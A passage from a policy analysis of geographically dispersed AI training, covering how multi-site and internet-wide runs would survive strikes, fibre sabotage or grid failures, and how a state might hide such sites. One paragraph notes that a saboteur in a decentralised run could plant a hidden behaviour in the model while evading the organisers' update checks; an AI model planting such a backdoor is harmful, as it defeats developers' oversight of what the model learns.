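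A run across 23 sites would be much better at surviving an attack. No site has more than 8% of the capacity. The 23 sites are in only 21 separate places, because two plants in Georgia are a few hundred metres apart and two in New Jersey are about a kilometre apart. If an attacker destroyed the three largest places halfway through the run, it would lose a quarter of its computing power and finish about 18 days late, provided the other sites could carry on together. Destroying the eight largest would delay it by about 60 days. To delay the run by a year, the attacker would have to destroy 17 of the 21 places.

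The ring makes that condition hard to meet. If one link breaks, the sites form a line and can still pass gradients to the middle and back. Each remaining link carries as much data as before, so a single break should do little harm once the software adjusts. Two breaks split the network into two groups that can't reach each other. Destroying two sites that aren't neighbours has the same effect, and in the worst case it cuts off nearly half of the remaining chips from the rest.

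Accidents alone would cause some breaks. Alcoa Fujikura's *Reliability of Fiber Optic Cable Systems* (2001) gives a rate of 2.13 failures a year per 1,000 kilometres of buried cable, mostly from digging, with an average repair time of about 14 hours. At that rate, a 4,800-kilometre ring would have about three breaks in a 100-day run, with roughly a 5% chance that one happens before crews have repaired another. The data are from 1986 to 1993, and Alcoa Fujikura was selling overhead cable as the alternative, so the true rate today may well be lower.

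Sabotage is a more serious problem because an attacker can choose where and when to cut. During the Paris Olympics in July 2024, saboteurs cut five of the French carrier SFR's long-distance lines between 1 and 3 a.m., as Berthelot and Deutsch (2024) report in *Newest Olympic attack cuts French broadband internet lines*. Tom's Hardware's *Overnight fiber optic sabotage disrupts telecommunications in several French regions* adds that the damage would have required an axe or an angle grinder. About 10,000 fixed-line customers were still affected after SFR's long-distance loops automatically rerouted traffic. Five cuts like these could break Epoch AI's ring into five pieces, and no public network has the capacity to carry the ring's traffic.

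Such an attack might be mistaken for ordinary theft or vandalism. Fierce Network's *Operators are sick and tired of the fiber cut security risk* reports that American operators counted 5,770 cases of theft and vandalism against communications equipment between June and December 2024. But crews can usually repair a cable within a day, so the attacker would have to keep cutting to cause a long delay. Extra links across the ring would make the network much harder to disrupt. At Epoch AI's prices, a 1,000-kilometre link costs about $60 million to lay, which is trivial for a project of this size. An owner worried about attack would surely build several, while a company concerned only with electricity supply might not.

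Electricity is harder to back up. Nine of the 23 plants are in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland. These nine supply the same regional grid and would power about 40% of the computing capacity. A failure of that grid, or of the gas pipelines that feed the plants, could stop many sites without anyone attacking a data centre.

Using many more sites would make each one easier to hide, and Epoch AI mentions this as perhaps the only real advantage of going beyond 1,000. But this network could not simply grow to that size. If the same chips were split across 1,000 sites, each site would have about 51 racks, and their ports could handle only 1.5 petabits per second in total, a quarter of what a single link needs. The switches alone would cost about $5 billion. An owner who wanted to hide among thousands of ordinary buildings would have to give up synchronising at every step.

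## How AI companies train across sites today

Epoch AI's 23-site network is hypothetical, but companies have trained large models in more than one data centre since at least 2023. Google did so for its Gemini models and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. The published accounts of these commercial runs contain few details about where the sites were. Most known distances and link speeds come from tests, which used smaller models or far fewer chips.

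### Google's Gemini models

Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, on TPUs in several data centres. According to *Gemini* (2023), by Google's Gemini Team, Google grouped the chips into SuperPods of 4,096. Each SuperPod split the model among its chips, and Google used ordinary data parallelism between SuperPods, so only gradients had to travel between data centres. Google's network was fast enough to synchronise the SuperPods at every step, so using several sites may have slowed training but should not have affected what the model learned.

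Google used the same approach for Gemini 2.5, with newer chips in groups of 8,960, again in several data centres. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the chips spent 93.4% of the run computing. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, give this as a goodput of 93%, against 97% for the smaller Gemini Ultra run. But about 4.5% of the steps computed for Gemini 2.5 were replays or rollbacks. The Gemini Ultra figure counts only useful new steps, and by that definition Gemini 2.5's goodput was

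0.934 × 0.955 ≈ 89%.

Neither run's goodput measures how much efficiency is lost by spreading training across sites. For Gemini 2.5, Google attributes all the time its chips were not computing to hardware failures, which would also interrupt a run in one building. Any wait for gradients from another data centre either overlapped with computation or was counted as computing time. To measure that loss, Google would have to repeat some of the training at a single site.

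Hardware failures interrupted the Gemini 2.5 training run several times an hour. With elastic data parallelism, each interruption delayed training by tens of seconds, instead of the ten minutes or more that Google would otherwise have waited for healthy machines. Training then continued at about 97% of its normal rate until the failed slice of chips returned. A strike on a data centre would remove a much larger share of the chips, and the software might not be able to reorganise training around the loss. It rarely failed to do so during the Gemini 2.5 run, but Google lost about as much time in total to those few failures as to all the successful reorganisations.

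Engineers would still have a good chance of restarting the run. For Gemini Ultra, Google kept several copies of the model's state in the chips' memory and recovered from an intact copy after a failure, instead of reading a checkpoint from storage. That could also work after a strike if at least one copy was in a surviving data centre. Both Gemini runs relied on a single program to coordinate all the chips, so engineers might have to restart that program elsewhere.

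The two Gemini reports don't name the data centres. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (2024), by Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros of the research firm SemiAnalysis, identifies two regions where Google has clusters of large sites. One has three sites about 15 miles apart around Council Bluffs, Iowa, and Omaha, Nebraska, and a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln. The other has three campuses around Columbus, Ohio. Google could train one model across several sites in these regions, but the paper does not establish that it trained Gemini there.

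A signal takes only about 0.4 milliseconds to travel 50 miles, and a company can lay its own fibre over that distance fairly cheaply. If Google did train Gemini within one of these regions, the runs provide little evidence about training across a continent.

### OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 in several data centres at once, but has said much less than Google about how the run performed. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), which OpenAI engineers helped write, describes training jobs large enough to fill most of a data centre, or several data centres "in the same grid". This description is general and may not apply to GPT-4.5. If it does, the data centres shared a grid, and an attack on that grid could have disrupted all of them.

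Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin are much farther apart, about 1,000 kilometres in a straight line. In 2025 Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, said the company's AI network could carry up to 400 terabits per second. A full set of 16-bit gradients for a model the size of DeepSeek v3 is about 10.7 terabits. Even a link with a tenth of the quoted capacity could carry them between the two sites in under 0.3 seconds. If each training step took several seconds, the sites could synchronise at every step and lose little time.

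That calculation shows what the network should allow, but Microsoft's announcements of the network do not report a finished model trained across both sites or a measured loss of speed. The announcements do show that a major developer expects to need such runs. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud, told the news site Semafor that training across data centres, or even across regions, might be the only feasible way to train some future models.

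In 2024, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote that OpenAI and Microsoft planned to connect several very large campuses for training runs spanning the country, and that Anthropic was expanding its training from one site to several campuses. They are well informed, but their account of a plan is weaker evidence than a company's report of a training run.

### NVIDIA's test over 1,000 kilometres

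NVIDIA made the clearest measurement of how much speed is lost by splitting training between sites, in a test using the design of its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 model. The company first trained on 3,072 GPUs in one data centre near Chicago, then on the same number split evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometres away. Training across two sites ran at over 96% of the single-site speed. The share of the chips' peak performance used for the model's arithmetic fell from 51% to 49%.

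NVIDIA kept the penalty small by limiting the traffic between the sites. In a tiny example of its method, each site has four chips and the gradient has eight numbers. The chips at each site first add up their gradients, and each chip keeps the site's total for two of the numbers. Each chip then exchanges its two totals with its counterpart at the other site. Finally, the chips at each site share the results among themselves. The link between the sites carries eight numbers in each direction, rather than the 32 it would carry if every chip sent its whole gradient across.

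The software also broke the exchange into chunks and sent them while the chips were still computing. This matters because a signal took 21 milliseconds to make the round trip between the sites, about twice what Epoch AI's rule of 5 microseconds per kilometre gives for that distance. Real cables rarely run in a straight line, and network equipment adds delay.

Patel and colleagues had warned a few months earlier that latency would be hard to overcome in synchronous training across the United States. They calculated a round trip of at least 43 milliseconds between the coasts. NVIDIA's result suggests that their warning was too pessimistic. If a step takes five seconds, 43 milliseconds is less than 1% of it, and software can hide some of that delay. Latency would be a much bigger problem if the sites had to exchange data many times within each step, as the chips inside a SuperPod do.

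Bandwidth probably matters more, but NVIDIA does not give the speed of its link. The gradients of a 340-billion-parameter model come to roughly 5.4 terabits at 16 bits per number. If each step took ten seconds, the link would need about 540 gigabits per second to send them within the step. With ten times as many chips working on the same batch, each step would take about a tenth as long, and the link would need ten times the bandwidth.

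Larger clusters have other problems that would not fully show up with 3,072 GPUs. In a synchronous run, one slow chip holds back all the others. Patel and colleagues describe a run by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, in which a few chips gradually slowed down. The cluster's performance fell from about 40% to 30% of peak, and recovered after engineers removed the slow chips and restarted the run. A dispersed run has the same problem, and engineers may find it harder to diagnose because the cause could be at another site or on the link.

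NVIDIA measured throughput but did not report comparing the finished models, though synchronising at every step should not have affected their quality. More importantly for deterrence, it did not report switching off either site. Each site should have held everything needed to continue alone. If so, and if an attack destroyed one site halfway through a run that would have taken 100 days at a single location, the other could still finish the work, 52 days late.

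### A run over 9,000 miles

In November 2026 the startup Core Automation reported a run over a far greater distance. *Hitchhiker's guide to training on compute islands* describes training a model with 32 billion parameters at two sites about 9,000 miles (14,500 kilometres) apart, over a link of 25 gigabits per second. The model's prediction error, measured in bits per byte, was about 1% lower than that of a model trained in the standard way with the same amount of computation.

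This is impressive because the link is slow. At 16 bits per number, a full set of model updates is 512 gigabits, which takes about 20 seconds to send. If a training step took 5 seconds and the sites waited for a full exchange after each one, their chips would be idle 80% of the time. Core Automation must therefore have exchanged updates rarely, compressed them heavily, or both, unless its steps were unusually long.

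Distance adds very little to the delay. Light in a fibre takes about 73 milliseconds to travel 14,500 kilometres, compared with 20 seconds for the transfer. A developer that already accepts infrequent exchanges can therefore put the second site on another continent with almost no further loss of speed, as long as it can rent enough bandwidth.

A 1% improvement in prediction error would normally take over 20% more computation, according to Charles and colleagues' formula. The gain may come from an outer optimiser, as it did for DiLoCo, rather than from spreading training across sites, and a rival could use the same method at a single site.

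Two sites are also the easiest case, since the learning penalty grows with the number of copies. The model is small by frontier standards. Sending a full set of updates for a model the size of DeepSeek v3 over the same link would take about seven minutes. Unless the sites compressed the updates or kept training while sending them, they would have to train separately for more than two hours between exchanges to keep idle time below 5%.

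Still, this run goes well beyond Google's four-region test of Decoupled DiLoCo, which used a 12-billion-parameter model within the United States. Sites 9,000 miles apart are almost certainly in different countries, so an attacker might have to strike both to stop such a run.

### Networks ready for larger runs

Google now says it can connect far more chips than any of these tests used. *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2026) says that the company's new Virgo network can join 134,000 TPUs in one data centre and more than a million across several sites. A cluster of a million TPUs would therefore need at least eight data centres. For NVIDIA's chips, the limits are 80,000 in one data centre and 960,000 across several, so the largest cluster would need at least 12 data centres. Both totals are close to the ten sites in the earlier example, although Google does not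 say how many of the data centres could be on the same campus.

In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Google's Vahdat describes the performance of such a cluster in general terms. He promises "near-linear scaling" to a million chips and gives a design target of over 97% goodput. A target for new hardware is much weaker evidence than the 93.4% Google measured during the Gemini 2.5 run, but it suggests that Google expects to handle failures better even as its clusters grow.

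Smaller customers can also rent a cluster that spans two sites. The cloud company WhiteFiber has joined two data centres 83 kilometres apart with 12 strands of fibre and offers them to businesses as one cluster, according to Lagonsin's *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (2026). *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), by WEKA, which supplies the cluster's storage, lists the link's capacity as 136 terabits per second and its round-trip time as 0.9 milliseconds. If those figures are right, the link could carry the gradients of a model the size of DeepSeek v3 in about 0.08 seconds.

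Both accounts are about a product and give no results from a training run. But the product makes ordinary synchronous training across two sites available to companies that have never built a long-distance network, so the required expertise is no longer confined to Google and a few rivals.

### Meta's Prometheus

Meta also trains across many buildings, but it put them in one place. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster in New Albany, Ohio, with hundreds of thousands of GPUs spread over conventional data centres, buildings designed for AI and structures that Meta could put up quickly. Miles of fibre connect the buildings so that they work as a single machine. Meta used the cluster's first phase to train Muse Wonder, which it released in October 2026 as its new frontier model.

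Muse Wonder is a recent example of a frontier developer choosing to train in one place. Meta reports goodput of more than 85% in pre-training and more than 90% in reinforcement learning. Its pre-training figure is lower than Google's for Gemini 2.5, even though Google's chips were in several data centres. The companies use different hardware and may count lost time differently, so the comparison can't show that dispersal is harmless. But it suggests that how a company handles broken machines can matter more to goodput than whether all its machines are in one place.

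This will become more important as training jobs grow, because larger jobs are interrupted more often. Meta's Muse Wonder runs were interrupted about once every 47,000 GPU-hours, or every 28 minutes for a job on 100,000 GPUs. Meta has since improved this to 54,000 GPU-hours. But it plans to expand Prometheus to about a million GPUs, and a job that used them all would be interrupted about every three minutes.

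At that rate, Meta will depend on fault-tolerant software, such as its method of restarting only the affected copy of the model. The same software would help a training run survive the loss of a building, so companies may gain some protection against strikes simply because they need the software to run very large clusters.

### When several buildings are one target

Two sites are separate targets if training can continue at one after an attack stops it at the other. This depends less on the number of buildings than on what they have in common, and it can vary with the kind of attack.

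| Run or network | Type of evidence | Distance between sites | Separate targets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra and Gemini 2.5 | Frontier production runs | Not given in Google's reports | Several data centres, possibly in one region |
| GPT-4.5 | Frontier production run | Not known | Several data centres, possibly on one grid |
| Muse Wonder | Frontier production run | One location | Several buildings, but one campus |
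| Atlanta and Wisconsin | Network, no reported result | About 1,000 km | Yes |
| Chicago and Ashburn | Test of speed | About 1,000 km | Yes |
| Core Automation's sites | Test of model quality | About 14,500 km | Yes, probably in different countries |
| WhiteFiber's sites | Commercial product | 83 km | Yes for a missile, less clearly for a power failure |

Meta's Prometheus campus is the hardest case to classify. A single drone could wreck one building and leave the rest standing, as Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres suggest. If Meta kept each copy of the model within one building, as it did in its fault-tolerance work, the copies in the other buildings might continue training. An attacker with a few small weapons would then face several separate targets.

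A larger attack would probably treat a cluster of buildings as a single target. The same aircraft or salvo of missiles could reach every building, and one set of air defences would have to protect them all. The attacker would also need to send forces to only one place, so hitting ten buildings there might seem less of an escalation than hitting one building in each of ten towns. If the buildings depend on the same substations, an attacker could stop the whole cluster by disabling those substations, without hitting any of the buildings.

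Regional clusters fall in between. The seven Google campuses that Patel and colleagues describe are far enough apart that no ordinary bomb could damage two at once. The analysts expected each of the two regions to reach about a gigawatt, and thought Google could eventually link them to train one model. Such a run would give a missile planner seven targets, but a failure across either region would remove about half its computing power, as much as losing five sites in the ten-site example.

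If a regional blackout removes a share f of a training run's computing power for d days and the other sites continue, the run is delayed by about f × d days. Losing half the computing power for a week would delay it by 3.5 days, or by the whole week if the other sites had to wait. Cutting the power is therefore a weak way to stop a run that can continue without some of its sites, unless the attacker destroys equipment that takes months to replace.

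Different companies can also choose the same area, which puts seemingly independent sites close together. Patel and colleagues expected Google's campus in New Albany to become one of the company's largest, and Meta built Prometheus in the same town. If a government planned to replace one company's lost chips with another's, the same attack might reach both.

An outsider may also be able to tell which sites belong together. SemiAnalysis noticed that Google was upgrading its Iowa and Nebraska sites with high-bandwidth fibre, and took this as a sign that Google would use them as one cluster. A foreign intelligence service could look for the same kind of construction work. Core Automation's 25-gigabit link would be much harder to spot, since many ordinary businesses rent connections of that size.

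## Public training runs over the internet

Startups and volunteers have trained models over much slower connections than the big AI companies use. They pool machines from many owners, who can usually join or leave partway through. The organisers publish more about these decentralised runs than Google or OpenAI do about theirs, including how long machines waited for the network and what happened when some dropped out.

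### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on 1 trillion tokens over 42 days in late 2024, using about 6 × 10²² FLOP. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a network of up to 14 machines with eight H100s each. Thirty providers supplied the machines from up to eight data centres on three continents.

The machines used DiLoCo and rounded their updates to 8 bits. They trained alone for about 38 minutes, then exchanged results over links of 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second. The length of the exchange depended heavily on where the machines were:

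| Location of machines | Typical exchange | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.7 minutes | 95.7% |
| United States and Europe | 6.4 minutes | 85.6% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 7.8 minutes | 83.0% |

Epoch AI uses a round figure of 7 minutes per exchange, which gives 84%. Some of the delay between continents came from the private-network software that linked the machines, so an owner with its own lines could probably reduce it.

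At one point, four of the 12 machines then in the network disappeared at once. Training had continued as machines gradually joined and left, but this sudden loss threatened to destabilise it, and the team went back to a checkpoint. This is the closest any public run has come to the conditions of a strike. The network lost a third of its computing power, slightly more than the loss of three sites in the ten-site example, and the team still finished the model. Jaghouar and colleagues do not say how much work they had to repeat.

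Adding a machine also paused the run for 30 to 60 minutes while it copied the model, because letting the other machines continue had caused small jumps in the new machine's prediction error. The pauses were tolerable when a machine was added every few days. An owner replacing several destroyed sites could avoid repeated pauses by adding the replacements all at once.

INTELLECT-1 was not a strong model even for its time. It scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while Meta's older LLaMA-13B scored 46.9% after training on the same amount of text in a data centre. On Epoch AI's combined measure of capability, it was about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which used a similar amount of computation at around the same time. Nobody trained a matching model at a single site, so any loss in performance from dispersal can't be separated from the effects of the training data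 and other choices.

### Consilience 40B and Covenant-72B

Nous Research, the company that developed DeMo, used it to train Consilience 40B on 1.2 trillion tokens. The training took nearly five times as much computation as INTELLECT-1's. In tests reported in *Covenant-72B*, however, a version of Consilience from its first run scored 24.2% on MMLU, about what random guessing would give, while INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%. These scores aren't enough to tell whether DeMo's compression, the data or something else caused the difference.

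Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, was much more successful. It trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, using about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, but the organisers accepted updates from at most 20 in each round, and from 16.9 on average. Anyone could join without approval, but each participant needed at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* puts the cost of such a machine at about $50 an hour, a price that excluded almost everyone.

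Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging results, so their chips were training 94.5% of the time. INTELLECT-1's exchanges took several times as long, although its model was a seventh of the size. The improvement came from SparseLoCo, which compressed each update by a factor of 146.

The bandwidth figures for this result are hard to reconcile with the reported download time. *Covenant-72B* gives a download limit of 500 megabits per second per node. Each participant had to download up to 19 updates, each about 16 gigabits at the stated compression, which would take ten minutes at that speed. If the limit applied to each of a participant's eight chips, the downloads would take about 75 seconds, which is close to the reported time. The run therefore probably needed links of several gigabits per second, which a data centre can easily get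 but a home usually can't.

The 94.5% figure also excludes work that the organisers discarded. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates each round, but only 16.9 had theirs accepted. The organisers kept spare participants to quickly replace any who left, and rejected updates that looked poor or copied. If everyone had trained honestly, only about 65% of the machine time would have gone into the model. A government using its own sites would have little reason to discard so much work, and could use its spare chips for other work until it needed them.

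Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model that trained on almost twice as much text. It did worse on several other tests, including HellaSwag, which measures common-sense reasoning (80.6% against 84.3%). The comparison somewhat favors Covenant-72B, because developers had learned to prepare better training data by the time its run began. But it is good evidence that this much compression need not seriously harm a large model's performance.

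### A network of consumer GPUs

In all these runs, each participant needed enough memory for a complete copy of the model. Pluralis Research avoided this requirement by dividing the model's layers among machines. It had already trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way when it opened a larger public test in May 2026. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new model, Pluralis-8B, has 8.6 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens in 40 days, using 3.1 × 10²² FLOP.

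Pluralis split the model into seven stages and assigned several machines to each. Each piece of training text passed through one machine per stage, and the corrections travelled back along the same route. This would normally produce far too much traffic for the internet, but Pluralis compressed the signals between stages about 100-fold. Machines at the same stage also averaged 5% of their weights every 20 steps, while training continued.

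The run used machines from 330 contributors. Most of the machines had consumer GPUs, and only about 60 took part at any time. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, but training speed stayed at around 170,000 tokens per second apart from two dips. For each unit of computing capacity, the network processed 63% as much text as a cluster of H100s training a similar model. The model's final prediction error was close to that of a centralised reference run.

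However, the network's reported speed and efficiency imply a total capacity of only about 40 H100s, equivalent to five of the machines that INTELLECT-1 used. That capacity includes 44 machines that Pluralis ran itself.

Because the model is divided this way, an attacker could stop the run by destroying every machine at one stage, even if most of the network survived, since all seven stages have to process every piece of text. One of the two dips happened when a single stage lost much of its computing power and held up the rest. Contributors supplied machines only for the five middle stages, and Pluralis ran the first and last itself. It also ran the service that admitted machines and renewed their credentials. Pluralis must have had all the weights, because it had machines at every stage and saved the checkpoints, although Avraham and colleagues present the design as one in which nobody ever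 holds the full model.

This method could let a state use sites too small to hold a whole model. But the state would have to spread each stage's machines over several places and keep an attacker from learning which machines held which stage.

### Why reinforcement learning is easier to disperse

The runs described so far were pre-training. Reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, is easier to spread out because most of the work is generating attempts at tasks. In a common version, the model makes 16 attempts at a mathematics problem and a program checks the answers. If four are right, the update makes those four more likely and the other 12 less likely. A machine that generates attempts needs a fairly recent copy of the weights, but it doesn't need to exchange anything with the other machines doing the same job.

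Harder problems increase the share of this easily dispersed work. If all 16 attempts fail or all succeed, the method has nothing to compare, so the developer discards them. For a model with probability p of solving the problem, this happens with probability

p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶.

At a success rate of 5%, the developer discards 44% of the groups of attempts. At 1%, it discards 85%, so it needs nearly seven groups for each useful one.

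Prime Intellect tested this approach on QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports that the run used about 4.5 times as much computation to generate attempts as to update the model. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 nodes took part.

In each round, one trusted cluster updated the weights and sent them out through relay servers. The 62 gigabytes of weights took an average of 14 minutes to reach the contributors. Collecting enough checked attempts for the next update took another 22 to 29 minutes, and the update itself took about 22 minutes. The contributors worked with weights that were two or more updates old, so these steps could overlap and the cluster's chips were rarely idle. In an earlier test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using weights up to four updates old made no visible difference to learning.

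A larger model's weights would take longer to send. For a model the size of DeepSeek v3, they take up about 1.3 terabytes, which would take five hours to send at the speed INTELLECT-2 achieved, or 18 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. The attempts sent back are only text, perhaps 200 megabytes for a round of INTELLECT-2's size, so a remote site mainly needs a fast download connection.

INTELLECT-2 improved only slightly on QwQ-32B, the model it started from. Its score on competition mathematics problems from 2024 rose from 76.6% to 78.8%, while its score for following instructions fell from 83.4% to 81.5%. QwQ-32B had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, so large gains were unlikely. The run is evidence that the logistics work, but weaker evidence that the method can produce a frontier model.

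The trusted cluster was an obvious target. If an attacker had destroyed it, learning would have stopped, even though more than 80% of the computing power was elsewhere. But the relay servers kept the five latest versions of the weights, so another cluster could have taken over. A state with several large sites could prepare for such an attack by giving two or three of them the software and chips to update the weights.

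Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting. Epoch AI thinks the success of this larger run prepares the way for bigger decentralised ones. The choice also suggests that using a single cluster remains convenient, even for a company that specialises in decentralised training.

### How far public runs are behind

The main public pre-training runs are still small:

| Model | Date completed or released | Parameters | Tokens | Computation in FLOP |
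|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | November 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B | June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10²² |

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest public runs had used about 1,000 times less computation than frontier models such as Grok 4. The computation used in public runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, public runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

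Epoch AI doubts that public training runs over the internet can keep growing for that long. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak. A network of that size could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, around 40 times the computation behind Covenant-72B. In a more generous comparison, the Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, roughly the price of a one-gigawatt AI site. Such a site could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 6,000 times the computation behind Covenant-72B.

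Epoch AI concludes that rapid growth could last another three to six years, which seems too long given its own figures. If public runs grew 20-fold a year, they would reach the Folding@home limit in about 15 months and the Bitcoin limit in just under three years. To catch up with the frontier after five and a half years, they would have to grow more than ten-million-fold, far beyond either limit.

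Growth may already have slowed. Covenant-72B came out about 16 months after INTELLECT-1 and used eight times as much computation. That is roughly fivefold growth a year, the same as Epoch AI's rate for the frontier. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but they don't suggest that the gap with the frontier is closing. Covenant-72B still used only about a thousandth of the computation of Grok 4, which xAI had released the previous year.

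Several groups have announced work on models larger than Covenant-72B. Macrocosmos says that distributed pre-training has reached the scale of 100 billion parameters, but a model of that size would have to train on about 800 billion tokens to use more computation than Covenant-72B did. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes a plan to train a model more than ten times as large as Covenant-72B on the same network. Even if it trained on no more text, a conventional model of that size would need 14 times the computation. 0G advertises a method called DiLoCoX at 107 billion parameters, though it describes DiLoCoX as a training framework and Covenant-72B as a finished model.

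### What a state could do differently

The limits from Folding@home and Bitcoin mostly reflect the difficulty of recruiting people to contribute chips. A government that already owned the chips would not need to persuade strangers to lend them, so the 1,000-fold gap is weak evidence of how large a dispersed state project could be. An average of only 135 B200s contributed to each round of Covenant-72B's training. The run's size reflects what a volunteer network could attract more than what the training method could handle.

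A state could also afford much better links. Suppose ten large sites trained a model the size of DeepSeek v3 with Covenant-72B's compression, over connections of 25 gigabits per second. Each site would download nine updates, about 1.3 terabits in total, which would take 53 seconds. If the sites exchanged updates every 30 steps and each step took 20 seconds, they would spend about 92% of their time training. Fast private fibre would raise that share but would be easier to spot.

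Secrecy would be the harder problem. Prime Intellect published a map of INTELLECT-1's machines, and Pluralis ran a public dashboard with live data on individual nodes. Covenant-72B's participants registered on a public blockchain, which also helped to coordinate the run. Openness attracted contributors and let them check that their machines were working. A secret project would have to do without that openness, and each extra site would add people who might reveal the project.

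Some public methods could nevertheless help a state keep its other sites hidden if a rival found one. Covenant-72B's participants uploaded their updates to Cloudflare, a commercial storage service, and downloaded everyone else's from there, so they never had to connect to one another directly. A rival that monitored one site would see traffic to a storage company and might not learn where the other sites were. The storage company could see much more, so a government would probably want to run the storage on its own servers. Pluralis's machines did connect to one another, which would make it easier to trace the network from a single machine.

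Public runs have also had to guard against participants who might cheat or cause damage, a problem similar to the covert sabotage in MAIM. Before accepting an update, Covenant-72B's organisers could test whether it reduced the model's prediction error on a small sample of text. They also scaled updates so that no participant could overwhelm the others with an unusually large one. A state could run the same checks on its own sites. These checks would probably catch a crude attempt to ruin the model, but a saboteur could plant a hidden behaviour that left the prediction error almost unchanged.

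## Mid-sized facilities and rented computing power

Public distributed training runs stayed small largely because few people lend valuable chips to strangers. Governments and large companies can use chips they own or rent. More than half of the world's AI computing power is outside the giant campuses that a military planner would consider first.

### Where the chips are

Researchers add up different kinds of chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, the computing power of one NVIDIA H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a million Google TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100-equivalents, because each performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world total at more than 15 million, and Epoch AI's figure for late 2025 was about 15.7 million. The largest site held under 2% of that, so a strike on it would have destroyed at most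 about 310,000 H100-equivalents.

The total is now much larger. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) finds that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If it grew at that rate in 2025, owners added about 11 million H100-equivalents that year. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, owners would add about 27 million more in 2026, bringing the total to roughly 43 million by the end of the year.

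*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports Epoch AI's count of the biggest sites in July 2026. More than 60 were running or under construction, with a combined capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power. Those two figures imply a world total of about 44 million, which looks too high for July, so the 12 million probably includes unfinished buildings. But even if all of these sites had been running, smaller sites would have held more than half of the world's AI computing power.

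The smaller sites vary a lot. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) lists over 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, the largest with more than 100,000 chips. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) gives two recent examples from the middle of the range, an 8,192-GPU cluster run by the cloud company CoreWeave and a 13,800-GPU cluster in France for the AI developer Mistral. Press releases are a poor guide to targets, because about 80% of the NVIDIA Grace-Blackwell chips the index tracks exist only in announcements, and owners have deployed just under 5%.

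Ownership of AI computing power is far more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's total. Google alone has about a quarter, or roughly 5 million H100-equivalents. A significant minority belongs to owners that Epoch AI can only list as "Other", and a government looking for a hidden project would want to know much more about those owners.

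Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the computing power shipped since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same data, adds that the American share reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips but 10% of the computing power, so its average chip is about half as powerful as one elsewhere. A Chinese developer would need more chips, and probably more electricity, for the same training run.

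These national figures come mostly from customs records, which show where chips arrived but not who uses them or whether someone later moved them.

An attacker would have to hit hundreds of buildings to destroy most of the world's AI chips, but a regulator trying to find out what most of those chips were doing could start with five companies, all in one country.

### A frontier run in 40 megawatts

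A developer may not need a giant site. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company used under 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that outside estimates of the models' training computation had typically been too high. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning and that many of the models used "considerably less".

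An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. If training uses 40% of that, and the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the number of chips needed is

10²⁶ / (9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000.

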